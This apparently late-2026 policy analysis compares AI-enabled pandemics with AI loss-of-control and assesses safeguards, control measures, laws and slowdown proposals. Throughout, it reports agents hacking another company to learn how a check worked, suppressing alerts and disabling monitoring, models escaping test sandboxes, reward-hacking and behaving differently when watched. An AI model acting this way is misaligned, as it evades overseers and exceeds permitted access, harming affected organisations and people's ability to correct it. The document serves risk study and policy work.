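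Britain was still working out its response in October 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government acknowledged that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies it is set up to handle, and said it was looking at how organisations could report near misses. A bill before Parliament would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Countries also have 24 hours to notify WHO once they judge that an outbreak could be an international emergency. That is quick for a disease outbreak but slow for a software failure like Knight Capital's, which caused its losses in less than an hour.

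Days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, two members of the US Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Homeland security officials could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a risky action by a model that its developer did not intend. This would give officials a legal trigger, one of the things Somani and colleagues found missing. But the bill had not passed by late November, when Lieu was pressing for a vote before the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). And a shutdown order couldn't reach copies of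 open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

China has gone further, at least in written policy. It classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

No government appears to have published the results of a full exercise for this kind of emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials facing an AI crisis. AI companies are rehearsing too. According to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water.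 But Curi found that the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, so the companies seem to be preparing for the political reaction as much as for restoring services.

Very little research addresses what to do once an AI system is outside human control. Gruetzemacher (2026) criticized this gap in May and proposed a framework for both containing the system and making infrastructure better able to withstand it. Planners for loss of control are still deciding what the emergency would be, while pandemic planners already know what they lack.

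### What people can undo

The harm from a loss of control is only partly reversible. People can restore a service or correct a bank balance, but they can't bring back anyone who died while the service was down. How much of the harm they can undo depends on how quickly they notice it.

Banks keep copies of their records, so they can restore a copy from before the damage and add the genuine payments made since. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day and discovers that an agent has been altering its records for nine days. It has to restore a copy at least nine days old and check 90 million payments. If it had noticed within an hour, it would have had to check fewer than half a million.

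Recovery can be slow even when no records are damaged. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which promptly failed. The customers' data had transferred successfully, but TSB did not return to normal until December. The shipping company Maersk was luckier in 2017, when the NotPetya attack destroyed all but one copy of the records it needed to rebuild its network. The surviving copy was in its office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the computer holding it offline before the attack. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days.

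Pandemics are much harder to reverse. Public health measures can end an outbreak, as they did with SARS, and vaccines can make a disease far less deadly. But once a virus has spread around the world, people usually have to live with it. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, and that took more than 180 years from the first vaccine.

### Working out who or what was responsible

Investigators often take years to establish where an outbreak came from. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, after long pursuing the wrong scientist. The origin of COVID-19 is still unknown.

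Doctors can treat patients before anyone knows whether a disease came from an animal, an accident or an attacker, because the treatment is much the same. Engineers dealing with an outage need to know the cause sooner, because the fix depends on it. They might fix a fault by undoing an update, stop an attacker by blocking their access, or stop an AI agent by cutting off its access to the model it runs on. If they mistake an agent for a fault, they may restore the system and leave the agent free to damage it again.

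Investigators usually find the cause of an outage faster, because computers keep detailed logs, but not always fast enough. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents a week before it learned whose they were. When an attack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline in November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, but the investigation was not finished. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The increase could well be real, but the count depends on how investigators decide that AI was involved.

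Attribution matters partly because it helps deter attacks. A threat of punishment deters someone if the chance of being caught, multiplied by how much they would lose from the punishment, is greater than what they expect to gain. For example, someone who could make $10,000 from a crime has good reason not to commit it if they face a 20% chance of a punishment they would pay $100,000 to avoid, since the expected cost is $20,000. States can be deterred similarly because they have territory and trade to lose. Deterrence works badly on a cult that welcomes disaster, or on anyone who expects to die in the attack.

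An AI agent has no money or freedom to lose. People can shut it down, but that threat deters it only if it has learned to avoid shutdown, which would itself be dangerous. The nearest thing to deterrence is telling a model that it will fail a test if it cheats. In Kouremetis's experiments, a warning like that greatly reduced cheating when it came with a list of forbidden behaviour, though the list may account for most of the reduction. In July, OpenAI's agents also expected a check on their behaviour, but they attacked another company to learn how the check worked instead of giving up. Fines and lawsuits can still deter the people who build and deploy agents, as long as investigators can trace an agent back to them.

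### Would loss of control give less warning?

Loss of control would give less warning than a pandemic at the start, since a payment system can fail in minutes and an outbreak takes weeks to grow. But in both cases most of the deaths would come later. Countries had reported about 4,300 deaths when WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, well under one in a thousand of the eventual toll. An outage would also have to last a long time to kill as many people as COVID-19 did, so engineers would have time to work on it after the first alarm. They would also have an advantage over doctors, because restoring the service removes the main cause of further deaths, while people who are already infected keep infecting others.

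Loss of control has arguably also given more advance warning. Researchers have measured how often models cheat, and OpenAI's staff had several signs of trouble before the July attack. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. Past outbreaks give a general warning about pandemics, but one person's plan to cause one might come to light only if the police, an acquaintance or an AI company noticed something. There have been plenty of warnings about agents like today's, but people have been slow to act on them.

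The claim is more convincing for much more capable systems. Somani and colleagues pointed out that models may behave differently in tests than in use. If a model hid its worst behaviour whenever it was observed, there would be fewer near misses, which would look like a sign of safety. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham in November that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It also thought that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months.

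Faster progress would leave less time to learn from each warning. Less than five months after the July attack, OpenAI had newer models that were much better at breaking into networks.

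## Can one pathway lead into the other?

Each pathway could in principle lead into the other. An AI system outside human control could cause a pandemic, and a person could deliberately cause a loss of control. A pandemic and a collapse of services could also make each other worse. Anyone adding up the risks from AI therefore has to avoid counting the same disaster twice.

### An AI system that causes a pandemic

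Researchers have warned for years that AI could design an unstoppable disease, as ABC News noted in September 2026. If an AI system did this against its developers' wishes and they couldn't stop it, the result would be both a pandemic and a loss of control.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend the standard argument for expecting very capable AI systems to turn against people. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system pursuing the wrong goal might try to take power from humans. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that seeking extreme power also has downsides, and that a more modest strategy may serve a goal just as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that taking power would be easy for a system far superior to humans, so those downsides would be small.

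Even if they are right, their reply isn't specific to pandemics. A system that still needed people to run its data centres would endanger itself by killing them, so for most goals a pandemic looks like a poor strategy until AI can maintain itself. An accident, though, wouldn't require the system to have a reason to want a pandemic.

The system would probably also need people to do the physical work, as they did in RAND's scenario. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, mentions that a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it escape from its developer. Recruits for a biological attack would still need skill, materials and somewhere to work. But the pandemic forecasts rely heavily on the fact that hardly anyone able to cause a pandemic wants to, and persuasion could weaken that protection.

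The July 2026 attack provides only a hint of this behaviour, in the agents' vetoed plan to email a researcher.

### A person who lets an agent loose

People have already tried something like the deliberate escape that Bengio and colleagues mention, though perhaps as a joke. In 2023 an anonymous user told ChaosGPT, an agent running on one of OpenAI's models, to destroy humanity. The agent searched the web and posted on Twitter.

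Releasing such an agent would be misuse, because the person meant harm. It would also be a loss of control if the agent then did things that neither its developer nor the person who released it wanted, and nobody could promptly stop it. The NotPetya attack of 2017 combined misuse and loss of control in this way, though it involved no AI. The United States and Britain blamed it on Russia's military, which was apparently aiming at Ukraine, but the program spread around the world and even hit Russia's state oil company.

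Cases like this fit badly into some published definitions. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as an AI system knowingly doing so. Neither definition applies if the developer wants the harm, though Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas overlap and leave some cases out.

Grey and Segerie point out that misuse can also lead to misalignment indirectly, if someone corrupts a model's training process. That person might be long gone by the time the model misbehaves, and the developer might never learn that anyone had interfered.

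Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse requires an AI system that is at least fairly well aligned, since nobody can carry out a plan with a system that ignores instructions. This argument is convincing when the person misusing the system wants to rule a country, but less so when they only want destruction and don't much care what form it takes.

### Services that fail during an outbreak

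The response to an outbreak depends on working communications. Doctors have to report unusual cases, laboratories have to send results, and health workers have to find people who may be infected. In May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's health service, which shut down all its systems to contain the damage. COVID-19 vaccinations continued, but the attack disrupted the system doctors used to refer patients for COVID-19 tests.

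Physical failures have had similar effects. Three months earlier, the winter weather that brought down the Texas grid delayed about six million vaccine doses across the United States.

Delays matter most when a disease is spreading fast. If a disease spread as fast as early COVID-19, a failure that delayed the response by eight days could leave health workers with four times as many cases. An outage might also slow a disease by stopping trains and flights, but people without heating or water often crowd into shelters, which could offset this effect.

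Conversely, a pandemic can make other crises harder to handle. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) cites COVID-19 as an example of how one crisis uses up the capacity to deal with others. At the worst points, Britain's health systems had little spare capacity. Engineers can fall ill too, so a payment system that failed during a severe pandemic might take longer to repair.

### Catastrophe through lesser harms

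Bales and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both argue that AI could cause a catastrophe without any single disaster being large enough to do it.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, in which one abrupt event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

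Her example is set in 2040, after years of AI-generated disinformation, mass surveillance, job losses and unstable markets. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust one another or their governments struggle to organise repairs. Failures spread to health care and communications, and regional conflicts grow into wars. AI-assisted bioterrorism is one of the background threats, but no outbreak occurs during the collapse. The collapse doesn't fully fit either pathway, because it begins with a deliberate attack but spreads through unplanned failures.

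Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That only partly answers the objection, since most of those economies recovered within a few years. She also doesn't say how anyone would find the point beyond which society can't recover, which makes her account hard to test before a collapse happens.

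Bales divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, their combined effect will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and the result will be a catastrophe. He gives four ways in which some harms could leave society less able to deal with others:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions and the people who work in them.
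- Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and so have less reason to fix it.
- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

He notes that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics. Such a society would also be easier for AI systems to take over, particularly if they had access to advanced biological weapons. A system too weak to defeat a healthy society might defeat one in crisis, so how capable a system must be to pose a danger depends partly on the state of the world.

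Bales doesn't claim that any of this is likely. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and sets aside most of the ways AI might help, such as better cyber defence. He also accepts that harms can offset each other, since a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents worse ones. The July attack had some of this effect by prompting the kill-switch bill in the US Congress.

The first of the three claims is already true, and the second is plausible given how failures made one another worse in Texas. The third has much less support. Neither Bales nor Kasirzadeh estimates how much worse the combined harms would be, and the argument depends almost entirely on that.

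### The same abilities

An AI system that can plan a long project, fix its own mistakes and persuade people is more useful to an attacker and would be harder to stop if it escaped control. That is why the categories for weapons and for dangerous capabilities overlap in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, as they acknowledge. The dangerous capabilities category includes deception, hacking and weapons design, whether malicious people, misaligned systems or accidents cause the harm.

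After describing the cyber risks of his company's models, Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that "biological risks may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind, according to The Free Press Journal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that commercial competition can make both misuse and loss of control more acute.

The abilities relevant to the two pathways don't always improve together. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was a large advance in hacking but not in biology. Better abilities probably raise both risks, but not by the same amount. Some people already want to cause mass deaths, so a more capable model could help them immediately. Loss of control also depends on a system's tendency to act against its operators' wishes, and GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests.

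### Are biological risks a good guide to AI risks?

People often use biological risks as a model for thinking about AI. David Manheim, who has worked on both, argues that the differences matter more than the similarities. He compares the two risks in general and expressly leaves aside how they interact, so his contrasts need testing against a case in which someone uses AI to cause a pandemic.

Manheim first contrasts the targets of pandemics and AI. A disease attacks human bodies, which have evolved defences and have been studied intensively. AI could do harm through bodies, computers, financial markets, courts or elections, and few of these are known to be robust. This contrast mostly disappears when someone uses AI to carry out a biological attack, because the disease still has to infect people. But evolution and medicine have prepared people for diseases that already exist, so these defences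 are less reassuring if AI helps someone design a new one.

He also notes that countries have health systems, laboratory safety rules and a treaty banning biological weapons to protect against pandemics, whereas ways of reducing the risks from AI were poorly understood and almost entirely theoretical when he wrote. Both sets of defences matter in an AI-assisted attack. The treaty bans biological weapons however they are designed, and doctors can respond to the outbreak as they would to any other. But preventing the attack depends partly on keeping dangerous AI help from the attacker, which is harder when safeguards on AI are weak. Bengio and colleagues report that most biological AI tools are open-weight, so their developers can't withdraw them.

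Manheim overstates compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He describes violations in recent decades as a few small, unsuccessful attempts, but the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing the treaty, and US intelligence agencies think several states probably have programmes now.

His last contrast is that doctors and governments know which diseases to report and to whom, while AI companies had no equivalent body to notify. That is now partly out of date, since the EU's AI Act and a California law passed in 2025 both require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. But disease reporting still begins when people are ill, whereas a suspicious conversation with a chatbot could come months earlier. For this kind of attack, the comparison with biology is useful for planning the response to an outbreak but of little use for working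 out how to prevent one.

### Why adding the probabilities can mislead

If a pandemic and a collapse of services each have a 10% chance of happening in some period, the chance that at least one happens is 20% minus the chance that both do.

| How the two events are related | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 0% | 20% |
| They are independent | 1% | 19% |
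| If one happens, the other follows half the time | 5% | 15% |
| They always happen together | 10% | 10% |

Adding the two probabilities gives almost the right figure for the chance of at least one catastrophe if the events are independent, but double the true figure if they always happen together. The overlaps described above mostly make the events more likely to happen together. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument suggests the opposite, because more obedient AI would make takeover less likely but could make misuse more likely. If this trade-off were strong, the two catastrophes would seldom happen together, and adding the probabilities would be nearly correct.

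The effect is much larger with a long list of risks. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Those chances add up to at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. If they overlapped completely, it would be about 22%, the highest estimate for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this combined probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

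Expected deaths, by contrast, total 200,000 in every row of the table if the pandemic and the collapse would each kill a million people. If the two always happened together and the collapse made the disease 50% deadlier, the total would rise to 250,000, even though the chance of a catastrophe had fallen to 10%. But if "pandemic" and "loss of control" were two names for the same event, the total would be only 100,000. Before adding two estimates, a forecaster therefore has to know whether they describe separate disasters that tend to coincide or one disaster counted twice.

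### When the division still helps

Despite these overlaps, the distinction helps people choose a defence. Shah and colleagues sort risks partly by whether a person or an AI system has bad intent, because the two cases need very different precautions.

Preventing the harm may require stopping a person, an AI system, or both. If an attacker relies on an obedient chatbot, cutting off their access may be enough, provided they can't get the same help elsewhere. The July attack had no human attacker to cut off, so OpenAI had to shut down the agents. If someone releases an uncontrolled agent, defenders have to stop both, because arresting the person would leave the agent running. They also have to stop both when an AI system recruits people, because it could look for others after police caught the first recruits.

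Shah and colleagues expect that defenders can handle most mixed cases by combining the precautions for each part, but think some combinations may need their own measures. The division between the two pathways is least helpful once services have failed during an outbreak, because a hospital then needs its phones, power and supplies back no matter who or what cut them off.

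## What would prevent each, and do the measures conflict?

Keeping dangerous help and materials away from attackers can reduce the risk of a deliberate pandemic. Preventing loss of control requires changing how AI systems behave and limiting what they can damage. Researchers have tested parts of both approaches, but nobody has shown that any combination is enough. Some measures against one danger make the other worse.

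### Keeping help and materials from attackers

A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter conversations and ban suspicious users. Filters can catch most of what refusals miss. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made 10,000 artificial attempts to get past a Claude model's safeguards, and adding filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. When the US Government Accountability Office tested chatbots in 2026, the safeguards triggered but did not stop the chatbots from producing attack plans, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026).

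Filters also stop people who mean no harm. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the filters blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests. Suppose 10 million people discuss biology with a model, and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 0.4% of everyone else would stop nine or ten attackers and about 40,000 other people. Some of those 40,000 would be developing vaccines or tracking outbreaks, so an overly strict filter can weaken the public health response to the same threat. Developers can reduce this problem by giving approved researchers fuller access, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

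Another approach is to remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes removing dangerous biology from the training data of small models. It was far harder to deliberately teach these models the subject afterwards than to teach it to models with ordinary safeguards, and the filtered models' other abilities did not noticeably suffer.

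The results for hacking are less encouraging. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Dangerous biology may be easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge, though that could change as models get better at working it out from general science.

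DNA synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, can check whether an order contains anything dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. They do this before a design is made into physical DNA, so the check doesn't depend on which AI model the customer used. Much of the industry has screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory. Little public evidence exists about how many dangerous orders screening has stopped. The biosecurity experts who expected safeguards to remove most of AI's added risk assumed that the law would require screening and that the strongest models would stay closed.

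Disease monitoring, cleaner indoor air and stocks of masks and vaccines can reduce deaths from an attack, though they can't prevent one. They also work against natural outbreaks, so the money would be well spent even if nobody ever used AI to cause a pandemic.

None of these measures has to be perfect, because an attacker has to get past all of them. But nobody has good estimates of how many attempts each one would stop.

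### Keeping AI systems under control

Training is the obvious place to start, since OpenAI found that its own training had rewarded the kind of cheating behind the July attack. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for a way to stop such cheating from leading to worse behaviour, such as sabotaging safety research. When they told a model during training that cheating was acceptable in its programming tasks, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. But the method requires developers to know what kind of cheating to expect.

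Tests before release can catch some of what training misses, but good results don't always carry over to real use. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Most of the agents in the July attack also ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a test scheduled just before release would have come too late.

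Restricting what an agent can reach works whatever the agent's aims are. If a bank caps an agent's payments at $100,000 a day, and the agent can't change the cap, the bank can lose at most that much a day through the agent. But 10,000 agents with the same fault could together lose $1 billion a day, so the bank also needs a limit on their total payments.

AI developers have had trouble making such limits hold. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking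 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Spare capacity in essential services protects people if preventive measures fail. In Sweden, where people rarely use cash, the central bank set a target of July 2026 for shops to be able to accept cards for food, medicine and fuel while communications are down. Such a backup works without anyone knowing whether an AI agent, a criminal or a storm caused the failure. But it is expensive to maintain, and a company that pays for it may look inefficient until it is needed.

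Dario Amodei draws a similar contrast in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In his view, preventing misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them, while preventing loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He leaves out the spare capacity that banks and phone companies can build for themselves.

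### Why open-weight models matter differently

The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Raschka used overall benchmark scores, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller.

For the pandemic pathway, the problem with open weights is that nobody can monitor conversations, ban users or withdraw the model after release. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that safeguards are also especially unreliable on these models. Filtering the training data before release can help. So can DNA screening and public health measures, which don't depend on the developer's cooperation. If open-weight models are only three months behind the best models, keeping those models closed gives governments very little time to improve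 the other defences.

Loss of control is less closely tied to openness. Leading companies are still testing the most capable systems, and an accident can happen during testing, long before anyone outside has the model, as one did in July. The danger from open weights comes later. If agents began running downloaded copies on other people's machines, no developer could switch them all off, although the machines' owners still could.

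Open-weight models can also help prevent loss of control. Researchers can examine them directly, and a bank that runs one on its own computers doesn't lose service when a supplier fails or a government cuts off access. So someone could favour open weights as protection against a collapse of services and still oppose them because of pandemic risk.

### What developers promise

Developers' safety frameworks state which dangerous abilities the developers test for and what they will do if a model has them. The thresholds for biology are fairly specific. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, required stronger safeguards once a model could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known biological threats. Anthropic's lower threshold, described earlier, is similar.

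The same OpenAI framework was much vaguer about loss of control. It had thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but it treated a model's ability to copy itself or undermine safeguards as a topic for further study.

The contrast was even greater in the August 2025 framework from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which described the exact scenarios for loss of control as speculative. For misuse, xAI aimed to have its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests, including ones about biological weapons. For loss of control, it relied on a test of whether a model lies under pressure and set the limit at 1 in 2, so a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. The two rates measure different things, but the second limit seems too high to be reassuring.

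The difference is understandable, because loss of control is harder to break into stages that researchers can test. But a company can set a threshold without a full scenario. It could commit to stopping a test whenever agents reach the open internet or interfere with their own monitoring, and OpenAI's agents have since done both.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have laws aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments made it similar to California's SB 53. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting binding duties under its AI Act.

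| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations in training | Same | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Catastrophe threshold | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | No fixed number |
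| Biological weapons | Expert-level help to create or release one | Same | Making attacks easier or more harmful, and accidents |
| Loss of control | A model evades its developer's or user's control | Same | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

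Both state laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the July attack involved such a model.

SB 53 is weaker on warning signs. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore argue that it didn't have to report a serious near miss.

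The state laws rely mainly on disclosure and fines, and neither lets officials block a dangerous model before release. The European Commission has more power, since it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

The United States has no comparable federal law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Mascellino, the accord's four layers are controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord covers both pathways, since it mentions biological risks and says companies should make sure their models don't hack into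 systems in unintended ways.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. A House bill from July would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

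That draft would also override state AI laws. A House draft from June would do the same for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The effect on safety would depend on how strong the federal rules were. A federal law that could block a model would be stronger than SB 53, but a weak one that overrode SB 53 would leave people less protected than they are now. None of these proposals appears to have passed.

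### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the state's investigation. Its title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

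The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is alarming, but some of these incidents may have been very minor. It's hard to interpret the number without knowing what counted as a loss of control or how long each one lasted, and the complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding those details.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to the reports it had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures show that other companies have had similar incidents, but that is a better argument for regulating all of them than for leaving OpenAI alone.

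California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those the state considers risky. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, too little to matter much to OpenAI. It could be far higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled. The order to change its practices would probably matter more than the penalties. If California wins, other developers would also have reason to expect lawsuits over unsafe tests, even when nobody is hurt.

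### Where the measures conflict

Restricting powerful models to a few approved companies makes it harder for attackers to get help, but it can leave everyone else dependent on those companies. Suppose every bank uses one of four AI suppliers, and each supplier has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. All the banks would lose their AI in the same year about once in 100 million years. If security rules left only one approved supplier, all the banks would lose their AI about once a century, and customers would have no unaffected bank to turn to.

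This conflict is mostly avoidable in biology, because customers such as banks don't need a model that knows about viruses. Other suppliers could follow Anthropic in offering everyone a version with strong biology safeguards. Governments could require this without reducing the number of suppliers.

The conflict between measures is harder to avoid for hacking. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that the skill of finding security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Hugging Face faced this problem in July, when the safeguards on commercial models blocked its investigation and its staff turned to an open-weight model. If a developer had made hacking help completely unavailable, Hugging Face would have been worse off, without the agents necessarily being stopped.

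Openness is easier to justify for hacking than for biology because defenders can respond faster to software flaws. A software company that learns of a flaw can often send out a fix within days, though its customers still have to install it. Public vaccination against COVID-19 began in Britain 343 days after China first reported the disease. So even if attackers and defenders got the same biological knowledge on the same day, attackers might benefit first.

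Testing can also create the danger it is supposed to measure. Evaluators often have to turn off some safeguards to find out what a model can do, as OpenAI did before the July attack. Without such tests, developers wouldn't know which models needed the strongest protection. The sensible response is to isolate the tests better and watch them continuously, which makes them slower and more expensive.

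Defending against fast attacks creates a similar problem. A bank may want AI agents that can block payments or disconnect computers within seconds, since people would be too slow. But agents with that authority could cause an outage themselves. Limiting how much one agent can shut down would reduce that risk but weaken the response to a real attack.

A slowdown meant to prevent loss of control could also weaken protection against misuse if it didn't cover open-weight developers. Suppose the leading closed developers halve their pace and open-weight developers keep theirs. A three-month gap would close in six months, and the world's best models would then be ones that nobody could monitor or withdraw. Open-weight developers might slow down as well, though, since they learn partly from the leaders' models.

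### Slowing down or building resilience

Amodei's September essay, which warned about a swarm taking over the internet, also proposed slowing the rate at which AI models improve. Besides the July attack, his reason was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. Amodei set out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
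2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. The second would need government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rival companies. Amodei is not calling for a halt, but he argues that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to study the models they have. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

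In November, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation. He added requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, as well as a speed limit to stop AI from taking over all the work of improving itself.

Amodei runs one of the leading companies, and he notes that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do this work without giving up their commercial advantage. His commercial interest is a reason to examine the details closely, but it doesn't make the plan wrong. The first step addresses a failure that has already happened. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May and June but let the tests continue. An outside evaluator with no deadline might have insisted on stopping them.

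Some campaigners think Amodei doesn't go nearly far enough. Alex Amadori works at ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. He responded to Amodei's June essay by arguing that the world has to restrict the development of powerful AI, not only its deployment, if people are to survive. The September plan partly addresses this, because its evaluators would examine models still in training and its later steps would limit the pace of development. But companies would still keep building more capable systems under the plan. If Amadori is right that nobody will be able to control such systems, a slower pace would only delay the disaster.

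Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and argue that it must become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on aligning every model or keeping it from the wrong people. They also think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will.

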